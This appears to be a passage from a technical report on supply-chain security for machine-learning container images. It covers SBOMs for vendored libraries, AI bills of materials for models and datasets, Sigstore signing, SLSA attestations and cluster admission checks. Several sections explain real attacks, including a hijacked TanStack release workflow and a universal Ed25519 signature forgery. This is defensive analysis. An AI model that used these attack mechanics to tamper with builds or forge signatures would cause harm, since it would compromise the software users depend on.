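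Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool, PyXSieve, to trace the origin of each copy. auditwheel changes the part of a library file that specifies where to find other files, but it leaves the program code alone. PyXSieve therefore hashes the code and looks the hash up in a database of libraries from Linux distributions. A match identifies the exact package, including its security patches. If there is no match, PyXSieve treats the library as compiled from the original source and, where possible, calls a function in the library that returns its version. It identified 94.9% of the copied libraries with at least one CVE.

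On a test set of 217 libraries, PyXSieve raised no false alarms and missed four of 777 flaws. For each of four existing tools, at least two-thirds of the reported flaws were false alarms. The finding of no false alarms for PyXSieve is partly circular, because the researchers used its own hash matching to determine the correct origin of 188 of the libraries. But identical program code is strong evidence of a common origin, and the researchers separately confirmed by hand the origins and versions of 97 libraries compiled from source.

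For ten chosen CVEs, the latest versions of 39 packages contained a vulnerable library and had Python code that could reach the flaw. Together, these packages were downloaded more than 47 million times a month. A common cause was an outdated build machine. The older standard build environment for wheels uses CentOS 7, which no longer receives fixes, so even a newly built wheel can contain an old, vulnerable library.

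### Putting the list inside the wheel

The builder of a wheel knows which libraries go into it, so the simplest solution is for the builder to list them in an SBOM. PEP 770, a Python standard written by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation and accepted in April 2025, reserves a folder for SBOMs, called `sboms`, inside the package's `.dist-info` folder. Installers such as pip must copy this folder when they install the wheel, so the SBOM ends up in the finished image, where a scanner can read it.

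A wheel can contain several SBOMs, so different build tools can add their own without overwriting one another's. The standard recommends SPDX or CycloneDX but does not require a particular format. The SBOMs go in a folder because adding a field to Python's existing metadata, which Larson also considered, would have required PyPI, pip and many build tools to change in sequence.

In a trial, Larson rebuilt Pillow with a development version of auditwheel that wrote an SBOM automatically. The scanner then detected the copied libraries. According to the forum thread *SBOMs for Python packages project*, the package URLs identified them as AlmaLinux packages because the wheel was built on AlmaLinux. A scanner can therefore check AlmaLinux's security notices and avoid the false alarms that PCRE2 produced.

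Later in 2025, Larson's *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* reported that more than 300 projects on PyPI included these SBOMs and that auditwheel and two related projects had adopted the standard. Maturin's *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)* describes a similar feature in maturin, a tool for building Python packages from Rust code. The feature can list the Rust libraries compiled into a package and any system libraries copied in afterwards.

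Fedora and Red Hat, by contrast, adopted the standard because scanners report flaws that the two have already repaired in their own copies of Python packages. The scanners treat these packages as if they came from PyPI. One suggestion in the forum thread *Encoding "origin" in wheel and dist-info metadata (for downstream security backports)* was an SBOM entry that identifies such a package as Fedora's.

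SBOM coverage remains incomplete. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that only 881 of the 1,878 packages with copied libraries used auditwheel, while the others relied on their own scripts. SBOMs from auditwheel also omit libraries that the builder compiled from source. Wheels built before the change have no SBOM unless someone rebuilds them. A user who sees an SBOM in a wheel could therefore wrongly assume it is complete.

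### An inventory of the PyTorch stack

The Linux wheel for PyTorch 2.15.0, released in October 2026, is about 514 MB. According to PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026), it requires seven general Python packages, along with NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit 13.2.2, cuDNN 9.26.0.51 and several other GPU packages. pip installs and records each of these separately, so the largest closed-source components are not phantom dependencies, at least in this version. TensorFlow 2.14 took a similar approach by making NVIDIA's pip packages an optional extra called `and-cuda`.

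A scanner that searches for vulnerabilities by PyPI package name may miss those in NVIDIA's security notices, which use product names. PyPI's *nvidia cudnn cu13* offers cuDNN for ordinary Linux PCs as a single wheel of about 504 MB. In April 2026, depscope's *nvidia-cudnn-cu13* (2026) listed one dependency, NVIDIA's cuBLAS, and no known vulnerabilities.

PyTorch's source code also includes libraries from other projects. An older copy of its *LICENSES BUNDLED* lists NNPACK and QNNPACK, which speed up neural networks on ordinary processors. When a builder compiles such a library directly into PyTorch's own files, scanners have no separate file to find. PyXSieve would miss it too, since it examines separate library files.

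The table works through the serving image described earlier, based on the records that each installer leaves. Individual tools will differ in the details.

| Part | What a scanner should see | What it may miss or misname |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu packages | Names, versions and sources, from dpkg's records | May report kernel flaws that do not affect a container |
| CUDA from NVIDIA's base image | The packages that apt installed | May label them as Ubuntu's, although NVIDIA publishes them |
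| CUDA and cuDNN from pip | Each package and its exact version | Any third-party code inside; flaws recorded under NVIDIA's product names |
| Python | The apt package, or conda's record if the tool can read it | A copy installed by hand |
| PyTorch | The package "torch" and its version | Libraries compiled into it; changes in a vendor's own build |
| Transformers | The package and its version | The exact source code, if the user installed a development version |
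| vLLM | The package and its version | Third-party GPU code compiled into it |
| Model weights | Usually nothing, because they download later | The model, its publisher and its revision |

A correct version number can mislead. NVIDIA's June 2026 PyTorch image, for example, contains a pre-release build of PyTorch 2.13. Python's versioning rules place a pre-release before the final version, so a scanner would flag the image for any flaw fixed in 2.13, even if NVIDIA had already included the fix. A scanner could also miss a flaw that is in NVIDIA's build but not in the official release.

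The development version of Transformers causes a similar problem. Many successive revisions of the source code have the same version number, so the number alone is not enough to determine whether a recent fix is present. When pip installs from a source repository, it records the exact revision in a separate file, but this helps only if the scanner reads that file.

Software installed by hand is even harder to identify. Bufalino and colleagues cite a study by Kawaguchi, Hart and Uchiyama in which scanners missed up to 70% of packages installed without a package manager. This matters for machine learning images because build files often download programs directly, as PyTorch's does with the conda installer.

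Developers can recover some of the missing information by running the software. PyTorch's `torch.__config__.show()` command prints details of how it was built, including the compiler and several of the libraries. According to Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, the company's engineers started from this output when they tried to reproduce the official build. But the output is meant for people, and ordinary scanners do not run the programs they examine.

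### Inventories made during the build

A team can also make the list while it builds the software, using a lock file that records the exact version of every package the build tool selected. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Syft and Trivy produced complete and accurate lists when they had lock files.

A larger study found much lower coverage for JavaScript. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of three tools with freshly generated lock files for 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. Syft listed 44% of the JavaScript packages and 100% of the Rust packages, Trivy listed 33% and 84%, and cdxgen listed at least 98.7% in both languages. The comparison included packages needed only for development, which a tool may leave out deliberately, so low coverage does not always mean that the list omits software the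 user receives.

Without lock files, Syft and Trivy returned empty lists. cdxgen, which *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) classifies as a build-time tool, could still produce a list for JavaScript by installing the packages itself. However, if a project accepts a range of versions, cdxgen may install and list newer packages than the ones in last month's release. The study did not cover Python, but a Python project that does not pin its dependency versions has the same problem.

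A list made from source code can also include software that never reaches the image. nd-crane analysed an SBOM that GitHub's tool generated for PyTorch's source repository. The SBOM listed 231 packages, some without version numbers, and only one relationship, so it did not show which packages depended on which. The PyTorch wheel requires far fewer packages. Some of the 231 may be needed only for testing or documentation, and a vulnerability in one of those would not affect someone who only installs the wheel.

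An inventory of the finished image avoids this error because it starts from the files that people will run. It also includes the base image and anything that later layers added or replaced. But much of the evidence of where the files came from is gone by then. The builder of a wheel knows that a library came from a particular AlmaLinux package, while someone who examines the image sees a renamed file and may need a tool like PyXSieve to trace it.

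The two methods work best together, and PEP 770 combines them for Python packages. The builder records the libraries while their origin is known, and a scanner collects those records from the finished image along with the ones from dpkg and pip. To check the whole image, a team can compare the scanner's list with its lock files. A package in the lock file but not in the scan may be a development tool that the final image leaves out, or one that the scanner did not recognise. A package only in the scan probably came from the base image or from a Dockerfile command that bypassed the lock file.

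## Measurements of inventories for models and datasets

A complete list of the packages in a vLLM image omits the model, which the container usually downloads when it starts, after any scan of the image has finished. The download includes the weights, a configuration file, sometimes Python code, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model processes. If the publisher replaces the weights or the tokenizer, a server set to use the latest revision can load the new files at its next restart, and a new scan of the image would show no change.

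Copying the weights into the image does not guarantee that an inventory will list them either. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US agency wrote with agencies from 13 other countries, allows an SBOM to omit files that are not code. A supplier can therefore follow the guidance, list every library and leave out the weights.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs inside the container and records the model as it loads. It lists the installed packages before a job, monitors the job for model loading, and saves a hash of the model file. The main test used a cancer-prediction model built with XGBoost, a library for decision trees, so it is limited evidence about servers that download large language models.

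### How an AI BOM describes a model

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) adds models, datasets and training details to a software bill of materials (SBOM). Both main SBOM formats now support this. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has an AI profile and a Dataset profile, with fields for describing models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group with more than 90 contributors considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. These include a model's architecture, test results and known limitations, and a dataset's origin, size and sensitive contents. The group made only five of the AI fields and six of the dataset fields compulsory, because it wanted a list that ordinary projects could fill in. SPDX's *AI* also requires each model's entry to state both the licence the model's publisher declares and the licence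 the list's author concludes applies.

The CycloneDX format represents a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset as one of type "data". A model's entry can contain a structured model card, references to its training datasets, and a list of the models it derives from. The standards body Ecma (2025) adopted version 1.7 of the format in December 2025.

The introductory samples for CycloneDX and SPDX do not include file hashes, so a reader could learn what the model does but could not check whether a downloaded file is that model. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a fictional text-to-speech model, its base model and its dataset, whose version is given as "SNAPSHOT". The sample from the SPDX AI Working Group gives a text classifier's accuracy and energy use.

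Both formats have a place for hashes. This CycloneDX entry has an invented name and shortened values:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "example-chat-model",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-org/example-chat-model@4f1c...",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "file",
      "name": "model.safetensors",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b2e..." }]
    },
    {
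      "type": "file",
      "name": "tokenizer.json",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c07d..." }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The package URL gives the repository and, after the @ sign, the exact revision. A code example from AI Security Wire attaches a single hash to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but models of that size usually come as many files. Separate hashes let a user check each file, including the tokenizer. SPDX 3.0 records the hash in the `verifiedUsing` field.

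Governments have begun to ask for these hashes. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries outlined the idea in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements in seven groups: the AI BOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The elements for each model include its producer, version, licence, the earlier models it derives from, and a hash of the weights or other model files. Those for each dataset include its origin, collection method, sensitivity and a hash. AI BOM authors who cannot access the model file should mark its hash as unknown.

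The G7 guidance is voluntary, and the working group warns that an AI BOM alone does not make a supply chain secure. Organisations also need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. CISA's July 2026 guidance made hashes a minimum element of ordinary SBOMs, but only for executable files, which normally excludes model weights. It added no elements specific to AI and referred readers to the G7 list.

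### The completeness of AI BOMs on Hugging Face

The largest measurement of AI BOMs, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), comes from the University of Alabama. The researchers collected records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a generator from OWASP, the nonprofit behind CycloneDX, that converts the information on a model's page and in its repository into a CycloneDX file.

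The generator also scores each file out of 100:

score = P × Σ Wᵢ × (fields present in category i ÷ all fields in category i)

Wᵢ is the number of points for a category, and P is a penalty. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields reduce it by another 5%.

| Category | Points available | Average share of points earned | Examples of fields |
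|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% | Format, serial number |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | Purpose, supplier |
| Basic description | 20 | 82% | Name, version, licence |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | Datasets, limitations, safety risks |
| External references | 10 | 68% | Source code, research paper |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and penalties lowered the mean score to 54.31. The scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7, partly because nearly every model earned the same 28 points in the first two categories. The 20 points for required structure are for details of the AI BOM file that the generator writes itself, so a score of 54 overstates how much the publishers had documented.

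A licence appeared in 73% of the AI BOMs and a link to source code in 59%. Only 39% named a dataset, 25% gave hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), 17% described technical limitations, and 10% assessed safety risks. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

Several fields were missing from every file, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics. Some publishers had probably provided this information. Erfan and colleagues collected evaluation metrics from Hugging Face where models listed them, yet the generator's metrics field was always empty. They acknowledge that the tool's method of extracting information may affect the results. The missing fields are probably due more to the generator than to the publishers, and the same could be true of the placeholder descriptions. Separating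 the two causes would require comparing a sample of the AI BOMs with the original model pages by hand. The team manually checked 100 files, but only to test whether it had copied the generator's scores correctly.

The sample has limits too. About 84% of the models generate text, and the study excludes private models and those with few downloads. It also counts each model once, so a model with 200 downloads affects the average as much as one with millions.

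A high score is weak evidence of a trustworthy source. The 269 models that tied for the top score included many compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, and third parties had repackaged some of these copies. None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues report is a hash of the model's files, so a publisher could fill in every field and still give users no way to detect a replaced file.

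### Collecting the information or recording the training

Developers often have information about a model that is missing from its public page and scattered across several tools. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that gathers this information into an SPDX 3.0 file. The program takes settings and test results from MLflow, a tool that logs training runs, and collects other details from GitHub, Hugging Face and the data-sharing site Kaggle. If one source lacks a field, the program tries the next. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, it uses a language model to read the source code and documentation.

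The team tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, including a chest X-ray classifier and an air quality predictor. AIGen filled in 124 fields, of which the team rated 59% perfect and 32% good (minor omissions). The team consistently rated details from MLflow and Kaggle perfect. The language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 running locally, sometimes made up information or lost context in long files.

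The test favoured AIGen because the researchers added MLflow to the eight projects themselves, so the most reliable source was always available, and because they graded their own tool's output. The 91% measures only the quality of the fields that AIGen filled in, not how many it missed. The limitations field was especially hard to fill in because the projects' files often did not mention limitations.

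*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) records the information during training so that nobody has to search for it afterwards. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings to a training platform but cannot run code on it. The platform trains the model in a container and hashes the input and output files. It then lists these files in a signed record using in-toto, an open-source framework for documenting each step in making software, and produces a signed CycloneDX file. The CycloneDX file also describes the training container and summarises a Trivy scan of its image. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a model file with the recorded hash.

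In tests on one computer with a consumer GPU, AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to produce the AI BOM, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That was 3% of the shortest training time and less than 0.2% of the longest. But the tests varied the number of passes through the data, and hashing time depends on the size of the files. A dataset of several terabytes would take much longer to hash, although that could still be a small fraction of the time if training lasted weeks.

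AIBoMGen's lack of flexibility is a bigger obstacle. It supports only TensorFlow, and only classification and regression (predicting a number) on tables and images. Developers cannot use their own training scripts, because a script that ran on the platform could falsify the record. Most teams that train language models write their own scripts, so they could not use AIBoMGen as it stands. Other research systems, such as Atlas, rely on processors with a protected area whose running code can be verified. This could allow custom scripts, but it requires particular hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues also note that researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak data from such protected areas.

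### Checking a publisher's claims

Many critics of AI BOMs object that the publisher usually supplies the information. Vandendriessche and colleagues call model cards self-declared statements. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and adds that the AI BOMs in SPDX and CycloneDX do not cryptographically link a model to the data and code that produced it. A publisher can falsely name a harmless dataset or make an honest mistake. Tools like AIGen and OWASP's generator would copy either claim, so an AI BOM with a perfect completeness score could still be wrong.

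Safronov and colleagues propose signed hashes for every dataset, training program, settings file and set of weights, with each record pointing to the ones before it. A hash is more useful than a description because a user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded weights.

This check fails if an attacker controls both the file and the list. Someone who takes over a publisher's Hugging Face account could upload new weights and a new AI BOM with a matching hash. The user therefore needs a hash from before the attack, or a signature made with a key the attacker does not have. According to CISA's guidance, a signature assures recipients that an SBOM is as its author created it, but whether the SBOM is accurate and complete is a separate question.

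Claims about training are harder to verify. Users have the weights and can hash them, but they rarely have the training data, so they usually cannot check a dataset's hash. A signed training record helps because a platform independent of the publisher certifies which dataset and settings it used to produce the weights. Users must then trust the platform and its protection of the signing key, but this is still better than trusting every publisher separately. If the developer started from an existing model, however, AIBoMGen records that model's hash but not how it was made.

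Even an accurate record cannot show that a model is safe. AIBoMGen would hash and sign a poisoned dataset as long as its format was valid. Safronov and colleagues similarly note that "trusted" does not necessarily mean secure in their own system. A hash also cannot confirm a statement about a model's limitations or intended use, so users have to test the model themselves.

Signed training records are not yet available to most people who run Hugging Face models. They can still hash the files of a revision they have tested, store the hashes separately, and refuse to start the server if the files change. This needs no help from the publisher and would detect a later replacement of the weights or tokenizer, but not a model that was malicious from the start.

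## What signatures and build records can prove about an image

A stored hash shows that someone has replaced a file, but not who made the original or how. Signatures and build records supply that information. They are reliable only if the key, account or build machine used to produce them is still under its owner's control.

### Digests, signatures and public logs

Pinning an image by digest proves that its content is unchanged, assuming nobody can construct a second image with the same SHA-256 hash. Docker notes that pinning does not prove who published the image. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, adds that a pinned hash can't show whether the bytes were right in the first place.

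A publisher signs an image's digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact image. To trust that this was the publisher, the user has to assume that the publisher kept the key secret and has to find the right public key, which can be hard. For years, PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an older signing system. According to Python's *PEP 740*, few uploads had one, and an investigation could not link most of the signatures to a public key. PyPI stopped accepting them in May 2023.

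What a signature proves also depends on whose key made it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, contrasts Linux distributions with language registries. Debian builds packages on its own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, then signs the result. Language registries such as PyPI accept finished files from anyone with an account. If such a registry signs the files, the signature shows that no mirror has altered them since the upload. But a file uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as one uploaded by the real author.

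A thief who copies a private key can sign malicious images without the owner noticing. This is harder if users reject every signature that is missing from a transparency log, which is public and append-only. The thief then has to publish each signature where the owner can see it.

These logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four entries a, b, c and d and a hash function H:

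root = H( H( H(a), H(b) ), H( H(c), H(d) ) )

The operator proves that c is in the log by supplying H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). The user hashes c, combines the hash with these two values, and compares the result with the published root. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, so a log with a billion entries needs only about 30. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive. The log also does not stop or flag a bad signature by itself, so the key's owner, or someone acting for the owner, has to watch for entries that the owner did not make.

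### Build attestations and independent rebuilds

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a file was built. Most attestations use the in-toto format, which gives the file's name and SHA-256 digest along with a claim about the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that defines such claims for builds. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists what a SLSA record contains: the source repository and commit, the workflow (the automated job that ran the build), how the build ran, and the date the record entered the log. A user can then require, for example, that an image come from a project's official repository and usual release workflow.

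SLSA's build levels rank build records by how hard they are to falsify. Level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that authenticates the record (SLSA, 2026). Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot alter another or access the key that signs the records. The levels do not rate the source code.

PyPI also accepts a simpler record, the publish attestation, which identifies the workflow that uploaded a file. It is weaker evidence of how the file was built, because a workflow could upload a file that someone made elsewhere.

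A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same file. Anyone can then check the build service's output by repeating the build and comparing the files, instead of trusting the service. If the files match, an attacker who wanted to tamper with them would have had to corrupt both builds in the same way, or the source they share.

Few Python packages allow this check today. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild the latest release of each of 34,005 packages from four registries. Their program looked up each package's source code, rebuilt the package with standard commands and compared the result with the published file. It accepted a match if the bytes were identical, if the archives contained identical files and differed only in details such as timestamps, or if the code was identical and the only differences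 were in a fixed list of harmless metadata.

The program rebuilt 49.1% of the PyPI packages without attestations, and 64.6% of those rebuilds matched, for an overall success rate of about 32%. The published figures imply a success rate of about 75% for packages with attestations. The attestations themselves explain little of that gap. When the researchers ignored them and searched for the source code in the usual way, the success rate for the same packages fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Projects that publish attestations evidently also tend to have cleaner builds.

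The failures usually came from missing information about the original build rather than random variation. When the program built a package twice, the two results were byte-identical for at least 93% of packages in every registry. One package, tidesurf, did not specify an exact version of the Cython compiler. The original build used version 3.2.3 and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different C code. Even an attestation can point to the wrong commit, because it records the commit that triggered the release workflow, and some workflows change the source after they start.

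Packages with compiled code matched far less often than those written purely in Python, since the result depends on the exact compiler and its settings. This is a problem for machine learning because PyTorch and vLLM consist largely of compiled code. Solarin and colleagues also tested 100 very popular PyPI packages that Google's rebuilding service, OSS Rebuild, does not support. Neither OSS Rebuild nor their own program could verify 71 of them. Outsiders can't rebuild cuDNN or NVIDIA's other closed-source libraries at all, because they don't have the source code.

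### Signing with a key that lasts ten minutes

Sigstore is an open-source project that removes the need to guard a private key for years. Developers sign with an account they already have, such as one on GitHub. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, a usability study, reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's public release in 2021. When an automated workflow builds and signs an image, the process runs as follows:

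1. The workflow asks its build platform for an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which workflow in which repository is running. The token uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons.
2. The signing program, usually Cosign, creates a new pair of keys.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow's identity for about ten minutes.
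4. Cosign signs the image's digest and throws the private key away.
5. It obtains proof of when it signed, either from Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, or from a timestamping service.
6. It stores the signature and certificate in the registry next to the image.

Someone who checks the image a year later will find that the certificate has expired, but the signature is still valid because the proof from step 5 shows that it was made during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The user also has to compare the identity in the certificate with the one they expect. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a malicious image with their own GitHub account, and the signature would be valid.

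Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, from December 3, 2026, describes a flaw that defeated the time limit. It involved Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that Sigstore accepts. An Ed25519 signature has two parts, R and S. It is valid for a message M if

S·B = R + k·A

where B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key, and k is a hash of R, A and M. Sigstore accepted the curve's identity point, which acts like zero, as a public key. With A equal to zero, the term k·A disappears, and with it the only part of the equation that depends on the message. Setting S to zero and R to the identity point then gives one 64-byte signature that is valid for every possible message.

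An attacker with one stolen token could get a certificate for this useless key and have the universal signature timestamped once. The timestamp covered the signature, which never changed, so it also worked for files the attacker created long after the certificate expired. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The fix helps only people who have updated the software that issues or checks signatures. A verifier that also required a log entry for every file would at least have forced the attacker to make each forgery public.

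### What a cluster checks before it runs an image

Companies often run containers on a cluster, a group of machines that software such as Kubernetes manages together. An admission check inspects each image before the cluster starts it. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) built a complete system of this kind and describe it in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*.

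In this design, a separate signing service does the work Cosign normally does in Sigstore. A workflow on GitHub or GitLab builds an image and sends the service the image's digest, an SBOM and a SLSA record. The service creates a one-time key and gets a short-lived certificate from the organisation's own copy of Fulcio, which keeps its main key in tamper-resistant hardware. It signs the three items, records the event in the public Rekor log and deletes the one-time key. The signature, certificate and proof of logging then accompany the image.

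On the receiving side, a program called FluxCD checks the registry for new images. Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules in Kubernetes, admits only images that meet all four conditions defined in the paper.

| Condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Signature | The key in the certificate verifies the signature on this digest |
| Authorisation | A trusted authority issued the certificate, and the identity in it is on the organisation's list |
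| Transparency | The proof shows that the signing event is in the log |
| Freshness | The log's timestamp falls within the certificate's period of validity |

The cluster also hashes the image it has downloaded, so an attacker can't pair a good signature with a different image.

As written, the freshness condition doesn't stop attackers from reusing old signatures, although Fotiou and colleagues say it does. It compares two times that both come from the original signing, so an image that met the condition in January still meets it in December. Someone who controls the registry could therefore offer the cluster an old version with known flaws and a genuine signature. To prevent this, the organisation would need another rule, such as a maximum age or a list of withdrawn digests.

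The team connected the system to GitHub and GitLab but did not attack it, and evaluated its security only by reasoning through three cases. If someone changes an image on its way to the cluster, the digest no longer matches the signature. If someone puts an unsigned image in the registry, or signs one with an unapproved identity, the cluster refuses it. However, if someone steals an approved identity and signs an image with it, the image meets all four conditions and the cluster runs it. The organisation can then detect the attack only by spotting an unexpected entry in the log. If a monitor checks the log every hour, detection can take up to an hour, and people then need time to respond.

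The organisation could also make the cluster wait to run an image until its entry has been in the log for a set time. This gives the monitor a chance to find the entry before the image runs, but it delays urgent security fixes by the same amount.

The paper has little data on overhead. New entries took about 12 minutes to appear in Rekor, and a cluster that requires full proof has to wait for them. Fotiou and colleagues call the remaining overhead negligible because the system only checks ordinary signatures. This is plausible for computing time, although they publish no benchmark. But someone also has to run the signing service, its hardware and the monitor.

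The main difference from an ordinary Sigstore setup is that the key never exists on the build machine. The benefit is probably modest, because an attacker who has taken over that machine can still ask the service to sign.

An admission check covers only the image it examines. An image built on a signed base has a new digest, so the base's signature does not apply to it, and the developer has to check the base before building on it. An image's signature also does not cover model weights that the container downloads after it starts.

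### Three attacks on the chain

The table shows how each kind of evidence fares against three attacks, assuming that someone checks it.

| Evidence | Moved tag | Stolen publishing credential | Compromised build service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned digest | Blocks the new image | Blocks it until someone updates the pin | Blocks it until someone updates the pin |
| Signature by an expected identity | Blocks it if the attacker can't sign | Blocks it if the credential doesn't also allow signing | Passes |
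| Transparency log | Exposes any signature the attacker makes | Exposes any signature the attacker makes | Shows an entry that looks normal |
| Attestation naming the expected repository and workflow | Blocks it | Blocks it | Passes, although a level 3 service is harder to compromise |
| Independent rebuild | Shows a difference | Shows a difference | Shows a difference, unless the rebuild uses the same corrupted inputs |

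In March 2026, attackers published malicious images of the scanner Trivy on Docker Hub. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* warns anyone who downloaded "latest" or one of three new version tags between March 19 and March 23. Pinning an earlier digest would have kept a team on the clean image, but a pin cannot help a team choose its next version. If the team had looked up the digest of "latest" during that period, it would have pinned the malicious image. A signature check is useful when choosing a new version because it can examine a digest the team has never seen.

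Many attackers use a stolen publishing token to upload a package directly, bypassing the project's workflow. The malicious release lacks the attestation that earlier releases had. pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, has an optional setting that refuses such releases. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed this setting's rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 real attacks, two of which were on PyPI packages.

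The rule flagged 17 of the releases, all from the five attacks on packages that had previously published provenance or attestations. The packages in the other seven attacks had no earlier evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare against. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 releases past the rule by adding evidence, in most cases an attestation from their own repository, because pnpm's rule checks only that evidence exists and not whose it is. Santos-Grueiro also tested a stricter policy that requires evidence from a repository the package has used before. This policy rejected the same 17 releases, and a stolen token alone would not be enough to satisfy it.

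Checking a signer's identity too strictly causes false alarms. A Sigstore certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag the workflow ran on. Many projects create a new tag for every release, so checking the full identity raised an alert for 83.7% of the PyPI packages with at least two signed releases. Accepting any tag reduced this to 14.0%. Users should therefore require the same repository and workflow but allow the tag to change.

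Waiting before installing new releases was more effective than either policy in these cases. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day delay would have avoided 36 of the 41. The delay works because other people install the release first and discover the problem, so it would work less well if everybody waited. It also postpones security fixes by a day.

Projects can replace long-lived PyPI upload tokens with trusted publishing, which gives a short-lived credential to a workflow that the project has registered. This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but anyone who takes over the workflow can still publish. In 2024, attackers published two malicious releases of Ultralytics, a computer vision package, through the project's own workflow, and later published two more using an old token that nobody had revoked.

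**A compromised build service.** On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files for TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, all with valid attestations. The attack later spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA, the attackers exploited a TanStack workflow that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own privileges. They proposed a change whose code planted altered files in a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow reused. When that workflow ran, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish and sign the malicious packages.

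The attestations accurately listed the expected repository, workflow and build service, because the code had run inside TanStack's release workflow. A user who checked every field would have accepted the packages. Malicious content can carry a genuine signature because the signature proves which identity signed the file, and here the attackers had taken control of that identity.

According to SLSA, the service that built the packages reached only level 2, although some news reports said the packages had level 3 attestations. SLSA says a level 3 service would have stopped this attack because it does not let one build plant files for another. How the build service works therefore matters more than the attestation's label. On GitHub, developers reach level 3 by running their build through a shared workflow that someone else maintains, so they have to trust the maintainer.

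A clean rebuild would also have exposed the malicious packages, because the planted code was not in the source. But so many legitimate packages differ from their rebuilds that a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, especially for compiled wheels. A simpler check, an alert for releases from failed workflow runs, could have caught the TanStack attack within minutes, because both runs that published the malicious packages had ended in failure.

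If attackers get harmful code into the project's source, every check in the table can pass. The service builds the code it received, the attestation describes the build accurately, and a rebuild produces the same harmful file. SLSA's newest version adds records of how each change entered the source, such as whether anyone reviewed it, but a reviewer can still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

### Who signs, and who checks

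The published adoption rates differ widely because they measure different things. PyPI (2025) counts uploads, so projects that release often count for more. Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest release of every package, including many that nobody maintains. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which favours active projects. Sigstore's figure, the earliest, covers 360 top projects in November 2024, the month PyPI introduced attestations.

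| What someone counted | Share with signatures or attestations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 360 top PyPI projects, November 2024 | Just over 5% | Sigstore |
| All files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Latest releases in four registries, including PyPI, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
| Sampled active PyPI packages, any release, 2024 to 2026 | 40% | Santos-Grueiro |
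| Docker Hub downloads that use Docker Content Trust, 2026 | Under 0.05% | Docker |

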